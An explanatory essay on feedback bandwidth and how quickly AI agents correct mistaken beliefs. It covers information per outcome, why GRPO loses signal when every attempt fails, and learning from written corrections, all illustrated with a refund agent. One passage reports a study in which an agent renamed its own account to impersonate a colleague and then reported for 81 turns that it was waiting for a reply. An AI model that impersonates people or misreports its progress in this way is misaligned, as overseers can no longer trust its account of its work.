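# Feedback bandwidth and how quickly deployed AI agents correct mistaken beliefs

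## What limits how fast an agent corrects a mistaken belief

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions in steps and observes the results. Most current agents are large language models, which learn to write by predicting text, with access to tools such as a customer database or a payment system. An agent's beliefs are whatever it takes to be true of its environment. A belief can be mistaken, often because the environment changed after the agent formed it. The agent can correct the belief only as fast as evidence reaches it, and only if it uses that evidence. Feedback bandwidth is the amount of useful information about its beliefs that an agent receives per unit of time.

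Suppose an agent decides 400 refund requests a day for a retailer. The retailer has cut its return window from 30 days to 14, but the agent still believes it is 30. The error only affects requests for purchases between 15 and 30 days old. Twenty requests a day, 5% of the total, fall in that range, and the agent wrongly approves them all. It also makes ordinary mistakes, such as misreading an order date, on 2% of requests, or 8 a day, and would do so under any policy. The agent therefore gets 28 decisions a day wrong instead of 8.

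*Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) simulates a company that revises its support policies over six stages. Superseded versions and old drafts stay among the company's documents, and no changelog lists what is new. Some of the test tickets fall under a changed rule, so an agent passes them only if it has replaced the old threshold with the new one. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the change easier to discover in one condition, where the agent starts with an earlier version of some piece of information and receives an explicit correction when it first uses it.

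### The stages of a correction

A correction passes through six stages. The agent acts on the belief, receives feedback, notices that the feedback conflicts with its beliefs, identifies which one is wrong, changes it, and checks that the change worked. Any stage can be the slowest, and speeding up the others then helps little.

The agent must first act on the belief, because a belief that affects no decision produces no evidence about itself. The refund agent gets a request in the disputed range every 72 minutes on average, so this step adds little delay. In a shop whose customers nearly always return goods within a week, the wrong refund window might affect only one request a month and go uncorrected for a few months.

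The delay more likely comes from feedback. The agent is paying people who should get nothing, and those people don't complain. If the retailer had lengthened the window instead, the agent would have wrongly refused some customers, and some of them would probably have pointed out the error the same day. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a theoretical paper on how agents revise their ideas of cause and effect, defines a steady state in which an agent takes the best action given its current beliefs and gets feedback that fits those beliefs. The agent then has no reason to revise them, so it repeats the action. A refund agent that hears only from satisfied customers stays in this state until it looks up the policy again, or until a reviewer or the finance department brings different evidence.

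An agent can also receive evidence against a mistaken belief and still not correct it. A single reversed refund looks much like one of the 8 ordinary mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply, even though two of its observations had shown the mistake. It was still waiting when the run ended after 22 minutes.

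An agent that notices an error still has to find its cause. The reversed refund may stem from a misread date, a wrong product category, a mix-up between two customers or an outdated refund window. An agent that accepts the most obvious explanation will reclaim one payment and keep approving 20 more a day. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026), a study of whether agents meet the requirements behind their instructions, describes agents that fix the reported instance but leave the underlying rule unmet. It also describes agents that fail to act after the problem has been identified. In one case, an agent's own replay printed the violation, but the agent made no edits across four submissions.

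Changing the belief may take seconds or weeks, depending on where the belief is stored and who has to approve the change. Checking the change also takes time, because the agent or its operator has to see decisions on both sides of the new limit, such as a refund on day 14 and a refusal on day 15. The update may also have damaged something else, so Devanathan and colleagues include tickets under rules that did not change. At 20 affected requests a day, a morning's traffic could be enough for a first check, but it takes a month if the only check is the monthly accounts.

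Two durations cover the whole sequence. Detection delay runs from the start of the error to the alarm, and takes in acting, receiving feedback and noticing. Repair latency runs from the alarm until a verified fix is in use. Their sum is the correction time:

correction time = detection delay + repair latency

Suppose an agent pays 20 refunds a day that it should refuse. If the alarm comes after six days and the repair takes one more, it pays 140 wrong refunds. Halving the repair time would prevent 10 of them, while halving the detection delay would prevent 60. Wang and colleagues divide failed runs along similar lines. Instead of a single label such as "wrong refund", they record separately where an error originated, how it spread, whether any evidence contradicted it, who detected it and what response followed.

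### Four properties of feedback

Richness is how much information one piece of feedback gives the agent. A reviewer might mark a day-20 refund "wrong", or "wrong, too late", or write that the refund window changed to 14 days on the first of the month. Richness is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If one of 16 policy rules is outdated and each is equally likely to be that rule, a message that identifies it carries 4 bits, because halving 16 candidates four times leaves one.

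In *LLM-as-a-Coach*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) apply the same arithmetic to the feedback that trains language models. A score from 1 to 10 carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A written comment of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 150,000 could in theory carry about 17,600 bits. Ye and colleagues warn that this is the channel's capacity and that the usable information may be far smaller. The refund agent needs little more than the number 14, so even a long comment is poor feedback if it omits that number. In *A Survey on the Feedback Mechanism of LLM-based AI Agents*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025) separate numerical scores from natural language, and sort human feedback into instructions, corrections and preferences.

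Frequency is how often feedback arrives. When people supply the feedback, its frequency depends heavily on the review rate, the number of the agent's decisions they check per day. If reviewers check 20 of the 400 decisions at random, they will come across an average of one outdated-window refund a day. If they check only 2, they will come across one every ten days on average.

Delay is the time between an action and the feedback on it. Suppose the retailer discovers wrong payments only when it closes its books 30 days later. By the time the first report reaches the agent, it has made 600 more wrong payments. Frequent feedback can still be late, as when a department sends a report every morning about last month's refunds.

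Accuracy is how well the feedback agrees with the truth. A reviewer who still works from the old policy sheet will approve the day-20 refunds, and each approval is false evidence for the 30-day window. *Learning under noisy supervision is governed* (2026) defines the feedback–truth gap as the extent to which a learner's picture of its environment matches the feedback more than it matches the truth, so an agent that obeys this reviewer perfectly has a large gap.

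Strength in some of these properties does not make up for weakness in others. For example, hundreds of customer ratings may arrive within minutes and accurately reflect how customers feel, but they give the agent almost no information about the length of the return window.

To compare channels, one can ask how quickly their observations separate a right belief from a wrong one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures this. Let P give the probability of each observation x if one hypothesis is true, and Q the probability if its rival is true. Then

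D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

is the average evidence, in bits per observation, that accumulates for the first hypothesis when it is the true one. (Natural logarithms give the same quantity in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits.) For a randomly chosen refund decision and an accurate reviewer, the probability of a mistake is 7% if the agent has the outdated window and 2% if it has the right one. The divergence is 0.07 × log₂(0.07/0.02) + 0.93 × log₂(0.93/0.98), or about 0.056 bits per check. A check that found mistakes equally often under both hypotheses would have a divergence of zero, and no number of such checks would expose the belief.

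### Context, memory and weights

The agent's belief in "30 days" may be in its context (the text in front of the model during the current task), in stored memory (notes that the system saves and brings back on later tasks), or in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The stored memories in *MemEvoBench* (2026), for example, include a 7-day return rule that an agent wrongly extends to used or damaged goods. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* that an agent can use an addition to its context on the very next task but has limited room for it, whereas weights persist but take more resources to update.

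### Learning from outcomes

Often nobody tells the agent what it should have done, so it can learn only from the results of its own choices. The simplest model of this is the bandit problem, in which a player chooses repeatedly among several slot machines with unknown payouts and sees only what the chosen machine pays. The refund agent faces a small version of this problem when it can offer either store credit or a repair to a customer whose refund it has refused. It learns whether the customer accepted its offer, but not whether the customer would have accepted the other one.

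Regret is the reward lost, over a whole run, compared with always choosing the best option. If 60% of customers would accept credit and 50% would accept a repair, an agent that offers 100 repairs loses 10 acceptances on average, so its expected regret is 10. Shufaro, Merlis and colleagues (2024), in *On Bits and Bandits*, write the quantity as the expected value of

Σ (μ* − rₜ), summed over rounds t = 1 to T

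where μ* is the mean reward of the best decision in that round and rₜ is the reward the agent actually gets. The same bookkeeping works for the return window. Count a correct decision as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and the outdated belief adds 20 to the agent's regret every day.

Rewards can also be sparse, meaning that they arrive rarely, often only once at the end of a long task. For example, an agent might work through a disputed return in 40 steps, looking up orders and writing to the courier, and receive a single mark when the case closes. If the mark is a "fail", the agent cannot tell from it which of the 40 steps to blame. The problem is worse when the pass rate, the probability that an attempt succeeds, is low. At a pass rate of 1 in 1,000, the agent will usually see hundreds of identical failures before its first success.

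### Two views of the bottleneck

On one view, the feedback channel sets the speed of correction. However capable the agent is, it cannot know on Monday about a policy change if no sign of it arrives until Friday, and if each check yields a twentieth of a bit, it will need many checks. Shufaro and colleagues make this idea precise by comparing two agents on the same task. One has already played many rounds and incurred regret while learning, while the other is new but can query an outside source. They ask how many bits the newcomer needs to catch up. A similar argument applies to training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a model can gain about 3 bits from each token of text late in pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, whereas a sparse pass-or-fail reward supplies at most one bit for an entire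 attempt. A retailer who accepts this view will hire reviewers, ask them for reasons and shorten the wait for their reports.

The opposing view gives more weight to what the agent already knew and how willing it is to revise its beliefs. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (Knoche, 2026) argues that sample-efficient learning depends largely on the representations a learner starts with. Strong prior expectations let a learner reach good conclusions from a few observations, and leading language models often learn a new notation from one example. The refund agent already understands calendars, receipts and return windows, and is missing only one number.

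How much a single observation changes an agent's belief depends on the prior, the probability the agent gave to a change before it saw any evidence. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) isolates this effect with text puzzles in which every failure produces the same uninformative observation. An ideal agent starts with a probability that a rule has changed and updates it after each failure. Suppose a reviewer who knows the current refund policy reverses a refund on a 20-day-old purchase. The reversal was certain if the refund window has changed, but had a probability of only about 2% if it hasn't, since it would then have to be an ordinary mistake. The reversal therefore multiplies the odds of a change by 50. An agent that began at 1% is now at 34%, and one that began at 20% is at 93%, though it still has to act on that conclusion.

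The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), which is also about training, tries to reconcile the positions. It accepts that success-or-failure rewards carry very few bits, but argues that those bits concern exactly what matters, and that a few are enough when the model is already close to the behaviour it needs, though not to learn a language from scratch. Much of the disagreement is then about how far the model is from that behaviour. If the agent finds 64 lengths for the return window equally plausible, 6 well-chosen bits are enough to identify the right one, and a reviewer can supply them in a single sentence.

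If the channel sets how fast the refund agent corrects its belief, doubling the number of reviews should roughly halve the time to the alarm. If prior knowledge and willingness to revise matter more, two agents that read the same reversed refund can behave quite differently. One might look up the policy within a minute, while the other refunds another day-20 purchase the next day.

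## How much information a success or failure carries

An agent that learns from outcomes finds out whether an attempt worked, but not what would have worked instead. Suppose the refund agent no longer knows the return window and considers every length from 1 to 100 days equally likely. If a colleague tells it "14 days", that leaves one candidate and provides log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, of information. If the agent can only guess a length and learn whether it is right, a wrong guess leaves 99 candidates and provides log₂(100/99), or about 0.0145 bits.

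### Bits per outcome

An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits when it happens. The result of a coin toss carries one bit, and an event with a one-in-four chance carries two. An agent that assigned probability p to the right answer therefore gains −log₂ p bits when someone shows it that answer. If the agent picks its answers according to those probabilities, p is also its pass rate.

A pass-or-fail result is worth −log₂ p bits if it is a pass and −log₂(1 − p) bits if it is a fail. Passes happen with probability p and fails with probability 1 − p, so the average is

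H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The average information from a pass-or-fail result is the binary entropy of the pass rate, p. When p is 0.01, a pass carries 6.6 bits and a failure carries 0.0145 bits. Because only about one attempt in a hundred passes, the average is 0.08 bits per attempt.

| Pass rate | Bits from seeing the right answer | Bits from a pass or fail, at most |
|---|---|---|
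| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.011 |

A result carries the most information when the agent is least sure what it will be. An agent that guesses one length at a time needs about 50 guesses on average to find the right return window among 100 possibilities. It needs at most seven questions if it first asks whether the window is longer than 50 days and then halves the remaining range each time.

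An agent that sees the right answer learns at least as much as one that sees only whether it passed, because it can mark its own attempt. Yet under the formulas, pass-or-fail feedback seems more informative when the pass rate is above one half. At 0.9, the result carries 0.47 bits and the right answer carries 0.15. But the 0.15 bits cover only the case where the agent's favourite answer is right, and seeing the right answer is more informative when that favourite is wrong.

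The entropy is a maximum because part of a result may concern something other than the belief in question. Suppose the refund agent considers the old and the new window equally likely but goes on approving under the old one. A random check then finds a mistake 4.5% of the time, midway between the earlier rates of 7% and 2%. The entropy of that result is 0.265 bits. Someone who already knew the window would still face 0.254 bits of uncertainty about the result, on average, because nobody knows in advance which requests the reviewer will pick or where the agent will misread a date. Only the difference, 0.011 bits, concerns the window. (The earlier KL divergence of 0.056 bits is a different measure.)

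A model also spends more of its training at low pass rates than the table might suggest. An untrained model that picks one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 has a pass rate of 1 in 100,000. If each tenfold improvement takes about the same amount of computation, as the scaling laws of pretraining imply, then a result carries at most about 0.08 bits throughout the first three improvements. Pretraining can still improve the model at these pass rates because the training text supplies the correct token at every position.

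### When every attempt fails

An ideal learner would use every fraction of a bit, but common training methods don't. In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, receives rewards and becomes more likely to repeat what earned them. Policy-gradient methods do this by adjusting the model's probabilities for each possible output, according to how far an attempt's reward lies above or below a baseline. (The "policy" here is that set of probabilities, not a company's rules.) Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, makes several attempts at the same task and uses their average as the baseline. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) gives the advantage, the number that sets how strongly attempt j counts, as

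Aⱼ = (rⱼ − r̄) / σ

where rⱼ is the reward for that attempt, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If one attempt in eight passes, the pass gets an advantage of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and σ is zero. The division then has no meaning, and standard implementations set every advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes. The same happens when all eight pass.

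For G attempts at pass rate p, *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) gives the probability of such a group as

p^G + (1 − p)^G

With eight attempts at a pass rate of 0.01, the chance that all eight succeed is negligible and the chance that all eight fail is 0.99⁸, or 0.92, so 92% of the groups provide no signal. At a pass rate of 0.001 the figure is over 99%, and at 0.5 it is under 1%. An ideal learner would still get about 0.12 bits from eight failures at a pass rate of 0.01, but GRPO discards them.

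Suppose the retailer tries to correct its refund agent by replaying a day's 20 requests in the disputed range, letting the agent attempt each one eight times, and rewarding refusals. An agent that believes in the 30-day window might approve 99 times in 100. On average, only one or two of the 20 groups of attempts will contain a refusal, and the rest will do nothing to correct the agent.

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) derives the pass rate below which most groups of attempts give no signal, which is about 8.3% for groups of eight. According to the paper, 85% of groups gave no signal at the worst point of training, which left the model "effectively frozen".

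Groups that contain a success can produce a large update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that the size of the update equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is √(k(G − k)) / G when k of G attempts pass. With eight attempts, that is 0.5 for an even split and 0.33 for a single pass. At a low pass rate, a long run of groups contributes nothing, and then one success produces an update about two-thirds of the maximum size.

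*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested what happens when all attempts at a problem have the same outcome. It used 190 mathematics problems that a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, had either always solved or always failed in 512 attempts. The advantages vanished, and the updates came mostly from a penalty on the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point, so training mainly kept the model where it was.

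*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) provides a less controlled case. GRPO showed no learning on a set of 30 prompts, and learned only after the researchers enlarged the set to 1,000. Identical rewards within a group would explain this, because a larger set contains more prompts on which some responses are safe and others are not. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the researchers did not report how many groups had identical rewards.

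Developers can discard the groups without a signal and draw new ones, as the training method DAPO does. At a pass rate of 0.01, this takes about 13 groups, or 104 attempts, for each usable group, so the developer still has to run the failed attempts. Other methods change the advantage itself. *EP-GRPO* (2026) cites RL-ZVP, which computes non-zero advantages from the model's uncertainty about each token. This lets training continue, but the model's uncertainty contains no new information about the environment, so the refund agent could not learn from it that the window had changed.

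The average pass rate can hide a lack of signal. If an agent always passes half its tasks and always fails the other half, its average is 50%, but no group gives a signal because the rewards within each group are identical. *SCOPE-RL* therefore measures the share of prompts on which the rewards differ within a group.

### Longer tasks, fewer outcomes

A success or failure gives less information per token when the attempt is longer. Toby Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the source of the estimate of 3 bits per token in pretraining, divides the information in a result by the computation used to get it. The first version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens on a competition mathematics problem, and a version from May 2025 used about 23,000. One bit at the end of 10,000 tokens is 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that a model writes a million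 tokens for software tasks that would take a person about an hour and a half, so the maximum there is a millionth of a bit per token. He concludes that the shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

These figures assume a pass rate of 50%. At 1% or 99%, the information falls by another factor of 12. The drop at high pass rates matters for an agent that is already good but needs to become reliable. If the refund agent gets 98% of its decisions right, a mark on one of them carries at most 0.14 bits.

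Ord cautions that the figures are upper limits, and that a model may absorb much less in either kind of training. Graded rewards for partial success could carry more than one bit, though perhaps only a few more that a model could use. Bits also vary in value, because whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board rarely is.

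Tasks have become much longer since Ord wrote. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks this with the 50% time horizon, which is the time a human expert needs for tasks that an agent should complete half the time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Ord used the doubling time of about seven months from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

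The horizon measures tasks by how long they take humans, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. Suppose an agent is five times faster and works around the clock. It finishes a one-hour task in 12 minutes and gets 120 results a day, which carry at most 120 bits. A 27-hour task takes it almost five and a half hours, so it gets four or five results a day. A laboratory can make up for the lower number of results by running thousands of copies at once, but it can't shorten the wait for each one.

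Even one bit per result is an optimistic estimate. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, where its average pass rate was near one half, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks had a pass rate of 50%, an attempt would carry about a third of a bit on average, because repeated attempts at the other tasks always give the same result.

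The horizon estimates are imprecise. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But results become scarcer because the horizons grow, and their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

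The refund agent has the opposite problem. It makes 400 decisions a day, but someone has to check whether they were correct.

### The price of missing information

Shufaro and colleagues convert bits into lost reward. Their agent chooses among K options for T rounds and gathers R bits about which option is best. R is at most log₂ K, enough to identify the best one. In the worst case, they prove, the agent's regret is at least of order

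√(K T log K / R)

"Of order" means up to a constant factor that does not depend on K, T or R. When the agent gathers all log₂ K bits, the expression reduces to √(KT), the standard result for bandit problems. Halving R multiplies the bound by √2, an increase of about 41%, and quartering R doubles it. With no information, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds because the agent's choices never improve.

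The proof starts from Fano's inequality, which limits how well anyone can guess from incomplete information. If K options are equally likely to be the best and the agent has I bits about which one it is, the agent picks wrongly with probability at least 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ K. With 16 options and one bit, it is wrong at least half the time. Each wrong pick loses the gap in reward between the best option and the others. As the gap grows, each mistake loses more reward but becomes easier to notice, because the information in a result grows with the square of the gap. The total loss is therefore greatest when the gap is intermediate.

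Shufaro and colleagues also show how well an agent can do. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one possible state of the world at random, according to its current beliefs, and takes the option that would be best in that state. With R bits, its regret is at most of order

log K × √(K T / R)

This upper bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of √log K, or 2 for 16 options, which leaves some doubt about how regret depends on the number of options. The dependence of regret on R is clear, because both bounds rise by 41% when R halves.

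They then simulated eight options, where one gave a reward 55% of the time and the other seven 45%. Among three standard algorithms, those that gathered information faster had less regret. A second experiment used 200 multiple-choice questions, a small language model and a larger one, with a penalty of a tenth of a point for each call to the larger model. One strategy called the larger model when it estimated there was enough information to gain. When Gemma 2B was the small model and the larger model answered half the questions, this strategy had a regret of 38 points, compared with 44.5 for calling the larger model at random. When the larger model answered 90% of the questions, the difference was only a point.

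Two assumptions limit what the bound implies for the refund agent. The first is that the best option stays the same for the whole run, but the retailer changed its policy partway through. The second is that outside information arrives regardless of what the agent does, but customers don't complain about wrong approvals, so the agent misses some of the evidence that those approvals were wrong. The bound also describes the hardest problems of a given size, so an agent that starts with good expectations may lose much less.

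### Few bits about the right thing

Reinforcement learning works on language models, although by this arithmetic it hardly should. The July 2026 essay that tries to reconcile the two views of the bottleneck starts from this contradiction. Reinforcement learning often produces strong gains within ten training steps, whereas ten steps of pretraining would achieve almost nothing. In a few hundred or a few thousand steps, it can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance.

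According to the essay, a reward's few bits all concern the task, whereas most of the information in pretraining concerns the exact wording of the text. As evidence, the essay cites models that train on their own successful attempts by predicting every token, which get far more bits from the same text but improve less than models trained by policy gradient. The comparison is imperfect because policy-gradient training also makes failed attempts less likely, while a model that copies only its successes learns nothing from its failures. It is still evidence against the idea that more bits always mean faster learning. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2023) likewise treats the choice of which information to seek and retain as central to designing agents that learn from little data.

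A rough calculation shows that a model can improve quickly even though each attempt yields at most one bit. If each training step uses 128 tasks with eight attempts at each, and the pass rate is 50%, the results carry up to 1,024 bits per step, or about 10,000 bits in ten steps. Choosing among a thousand ways of working that the model already knows takes only 10 bits. Much of the information in the results will be redundant or wasted, but the model could lose nearly all of it and still have enough to make that choice.

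The objection therefore implies that a model needs fewer bits, but it does not change how many the model receives. At a pass rate of 1%, the same training step carries at most 83 bits, and only about 10 of the 128 groups give GRPO any signal. The essay accepts this and argues that developers rely on mid-training, which is further text prediction on examples close to the behaviour they want, because it raises the pass rate enough for reinforcement learning to start.

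Ord reconciles the two differently, suggesting that reinforcement learning may teach narrow skills very deeply and that the shortage of information appears as a lack of breadth. The essay agrees that the gains are narrow, but adds that pretraining looks broad mainly because text contains so many different tasks. METR's November results are partly consistent with this view. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations that the models designed useful. But success on such tasks is hard to define and slow to confirm, so training has supplied few reliable rewards for them. That would hold the models back even if what they learned elsewhere carried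 over well.

The refund agent lacks only one number, but training by reward is a poor way to supply it. An agent confident that the window is 30 days almost never refuses a day-20 request, so there is rarely a correct refusal to reward. If a reviewer marks the approval of such a request "wrong" and the agent believes the reviewer, it can rule out a window of 20 days or more without any training. That still leaves 19 possible lengths.

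## What explanations and corrections add to a bare outcome

If a reviewer only marks a day-20 refund "wrong", the agent is left with 19 possible return windows. If the reviewer adds that the limit is now 14 days, only one remains. The retailer pays for one check either way, so the extra sentence speeds up the correction at little extra cost, if it is true and the agent can use it.

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) models this kind of learning mathematically. The model resembles a bandit problem, except that the agent never sees its reward. The agent takes an action, reads text about that action, and has to work out from the text which actions earn the highest reward.

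### Ruling out hypotheses

The agent starts with a set of hypotheses, each of which specifies the reward for every action and the feedback that would follow it. For the refund agent, one hypothesis is that the window is 30 days and that reviewers reverse any later refund.

After each piece of feedback, a verifier gives every hypothesis a penalty, which is zero if the hypothesis is consistent with the feedback and positive if it isn't. For example, if a refund made on day 20 is reversed, that counts against the hypothesis of a 30-day refund window. A hypothesis can be consistent with the feedback and still be false. Xu and colleagues give the example of a coin whose chance of heads is 0, 0.1 or 0.5. If the agent guesses heads and reads "match", it can rule out 0 but not 0.1 or 0.5. A comment that the coin seems to favour tails would give the agent more information than "match" or "miss".

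Xu and colleagues define the transfer eluder dimension to measure how hard a problem is. It is the length of the longest list of actions that can be built under one rule. An action can join the list only if two hypotheses fit the feedback on every action already there but still disagree noticeably about the new action's reward. If the dimension is small, feedback on a few actions is enough to predict the rewards of all the others.

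The main example is a hidden sequence of L reasoning steps with S possibilities each. The reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. The table shows how the dimension grows under four kinds of feedback and its value, ignoring constants, for six steps with ten possibilities each.

| Feedback on an attempt | Order of growth | S = 10, L = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are right | S^L | 1,000,000 |
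| Position of the first wrong step | S × L | 60 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | L | 6 |
| The full solution | constant | 1 |

Suppose a task has six steps, each with ten options, only one of which is right. If the agent learns only whether an attempt passed or failed, it can't tell an attempt with five right steps from one with none, so it may have to try every combination. If it also learns the position of the first wrong step, it can vary that step until the reported error moves further along. This takes at most nine failures per step, for a total of at most 54 and an average of 27. If the feedback also supplies the right option for that step, each failure settles at least one step, so the agent fails at most six times.

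In this example, knowing the position of the error saves far more attempts than knowing the correction. The reverse can be true for the refund agent. If it already knows that its return window is wrong, it has only one step to fix, with perhaps 100 possible values, so only the correction helps. An agent that doesn't yet know the cause of its error needs the position first.

Xu and colleagues also prove that, by this measure, text is never harder to learn from than rewards if the text lets the agent distinguish any two hypotheses that predict different rewards. Feedback from a reviewer who comments only on the politeness of the agent's emails does not meet that condition.

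### What the guarantee assumes

HELiX, the algorithm that Xu and colleagues built on this model, keeps the hypotheses that fit the feedback so far. If one action is best under all of them, it takes that action. Otherwise it acts on whichever hypothesis promises the highest reward. Apart from logarithmic factors, its regret after T rounds is at most of order

T^(3/4) × (log N)^(1/4) × √d

where d is the transfer eluder dimension and N is the number of hypotheses that the verifier can tell apart. The average loss per round shrinks towards zero, though halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. In the example, moving from a pass or fail to the position of the first error cuts √d from 1,000 to about 8.

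The guarantee holds only if the true hypothesis is among the candidates and the agent can work out which actions each hypothesis favours. If the retailer now allows 14 days for electronics and 30 for clothes, an agent that considers only a single window for all goods has no correct candidate. The agent must also be able to interpret the feedback, because a note that gives the new limit in a reviewer's private shorthand may not help it rule out any hypotheses.

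Above all, the feedback must be unbiased, which means that on average no hypothesis gets a lower penalty than the true one. Unbiased feedback can still contain random errors. Suppose a reviewer who knows the new 14-day policy ticks the wrong box one time in ten. On day-20 refunds, the 14-day hypothesis then conflicts with a tenth of the marks and the 30-day hypothesis with nine tenths. But a reviewer using the old 30-day policy sheet gives biased feedback, because the 30-day hypothesis fits every mark.

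The dimension can be infinite even for some trivial problems, such as when the feedback identifies the best action but not the rewards of the others. It also can't be estimated directly for a language model. Xu and colleagues tested HELiX on the games Battleship and Minesweeper, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to propose hypotheses and score actions. HELiX earned more reward than the same model reasoning from one hypothesis at a time. They caution that language models may not reliably propose hypotheses that are both varied and faithful to the evidence.

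### From an error message to a signal on every token

In that model, feedback helps the agent choose its next action but does not change the agent's weights. A developer who wants a correction to last can train on it, but GRPO can train only on a number. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which trains on text. It relies on a language model's ability to recognise its own mistake, as it often can, after reading the error message.

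In one example from Hübotter and colleagues, the task is to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes one that includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." SDPO then gives the same model the task and the feedback, and has it compute how probable each token of its original answer is, without generating a new answer. Hübotter and colleagues call the model in this role the self-teacher.

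Most tokens are about as probable as before, but the "+ 1" that extends the range to n has become less so. The advantage of the token at position t is

Aₜ = log [ P(token given task, feedback and earlier tokens) / P(token given task and earlier tokens) ]

If the feedback lowers the probability of "+ 1" from 80% to 10%, the advantage of "+ 1" is ln(0.10/0.80), or about −2.1. A token whose probability hasn't changed gets zero. Training then moves the model's predictions without the feedback towards those of the self-teacher. SDPO does this for the 100 most likely tokens at each position, so it also raises the probability of alternatives that the self-teacher rates as more likely. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, including the correct ones.

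The method can therefore learn from a group of attempts that all fail. Suppose the refund agent approves a day-20 request in all eight attempts, so GRPO discards the group. With the reviewer's note about the 14-day limit in its context, the same model's probability of approving might fall from 99% to 1%. The advantage on "approve" is then −4.6, which can be computed from the first attempt alone.

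Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the 131 programming problems of LiveCodeBench v6. Half of each problem's tests supplied feedback during training, and the full set determined the final score. The model solved 27.9% of the problems before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated attempts. Because training and scoring used the same problems, the result is better evidence of how well the model absorbed corrections than of how well it would do on new problems.

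Some of the improvement comes from the content of the feedback and some from applying it to particular tokens. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the advantages over each attempt, so that every token in it again got the same value, SDPO did worse than before but still better than GRPO.

Error messages account for only part of the gain. SDPO's self-teacher also receives a successful attempt at the same problem, if the model has produced one. After 60 training steps, accuracy was 39.9% with only the error output, 42.6% with only a successful attempt, and 48.3% with both. An error message often shows that something failed but not what would have worked.

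*Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies learning when successes are scarce. The model had one attempt per problem, so no parallel attempt could supply a solution. On a task in an unfamiliar programming language, a variant of SDPO reached 0.57% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 35.80% when the model wrote down the likely cause of each failure and kept a list of lessons for later problems. The environment supplied the same feedback in both cases, so the gain came from interpreting it.

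Raw feedback can still help if the model gets enough of it. Hübotter and colleagues picked nine problems on which Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of succeeding even once in 64 attempts, and trained on one problem at a time. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for a conversation that kept the feedback in context. The self-teacher could not solve most of these problems at the start either, and the model reached solutions through many partial corrections.

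### Critiques, solutions and the limits of a better teacher

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used written critiques instead of error messages. The large model Qwen3-235B criticised answers from the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. In the self-distillation method, the small model revises its answer after reading the critique, and training makes it more likely to give a successful revision at the first attempt. In the second method, feedback modeling, it also learns to predict the critique.

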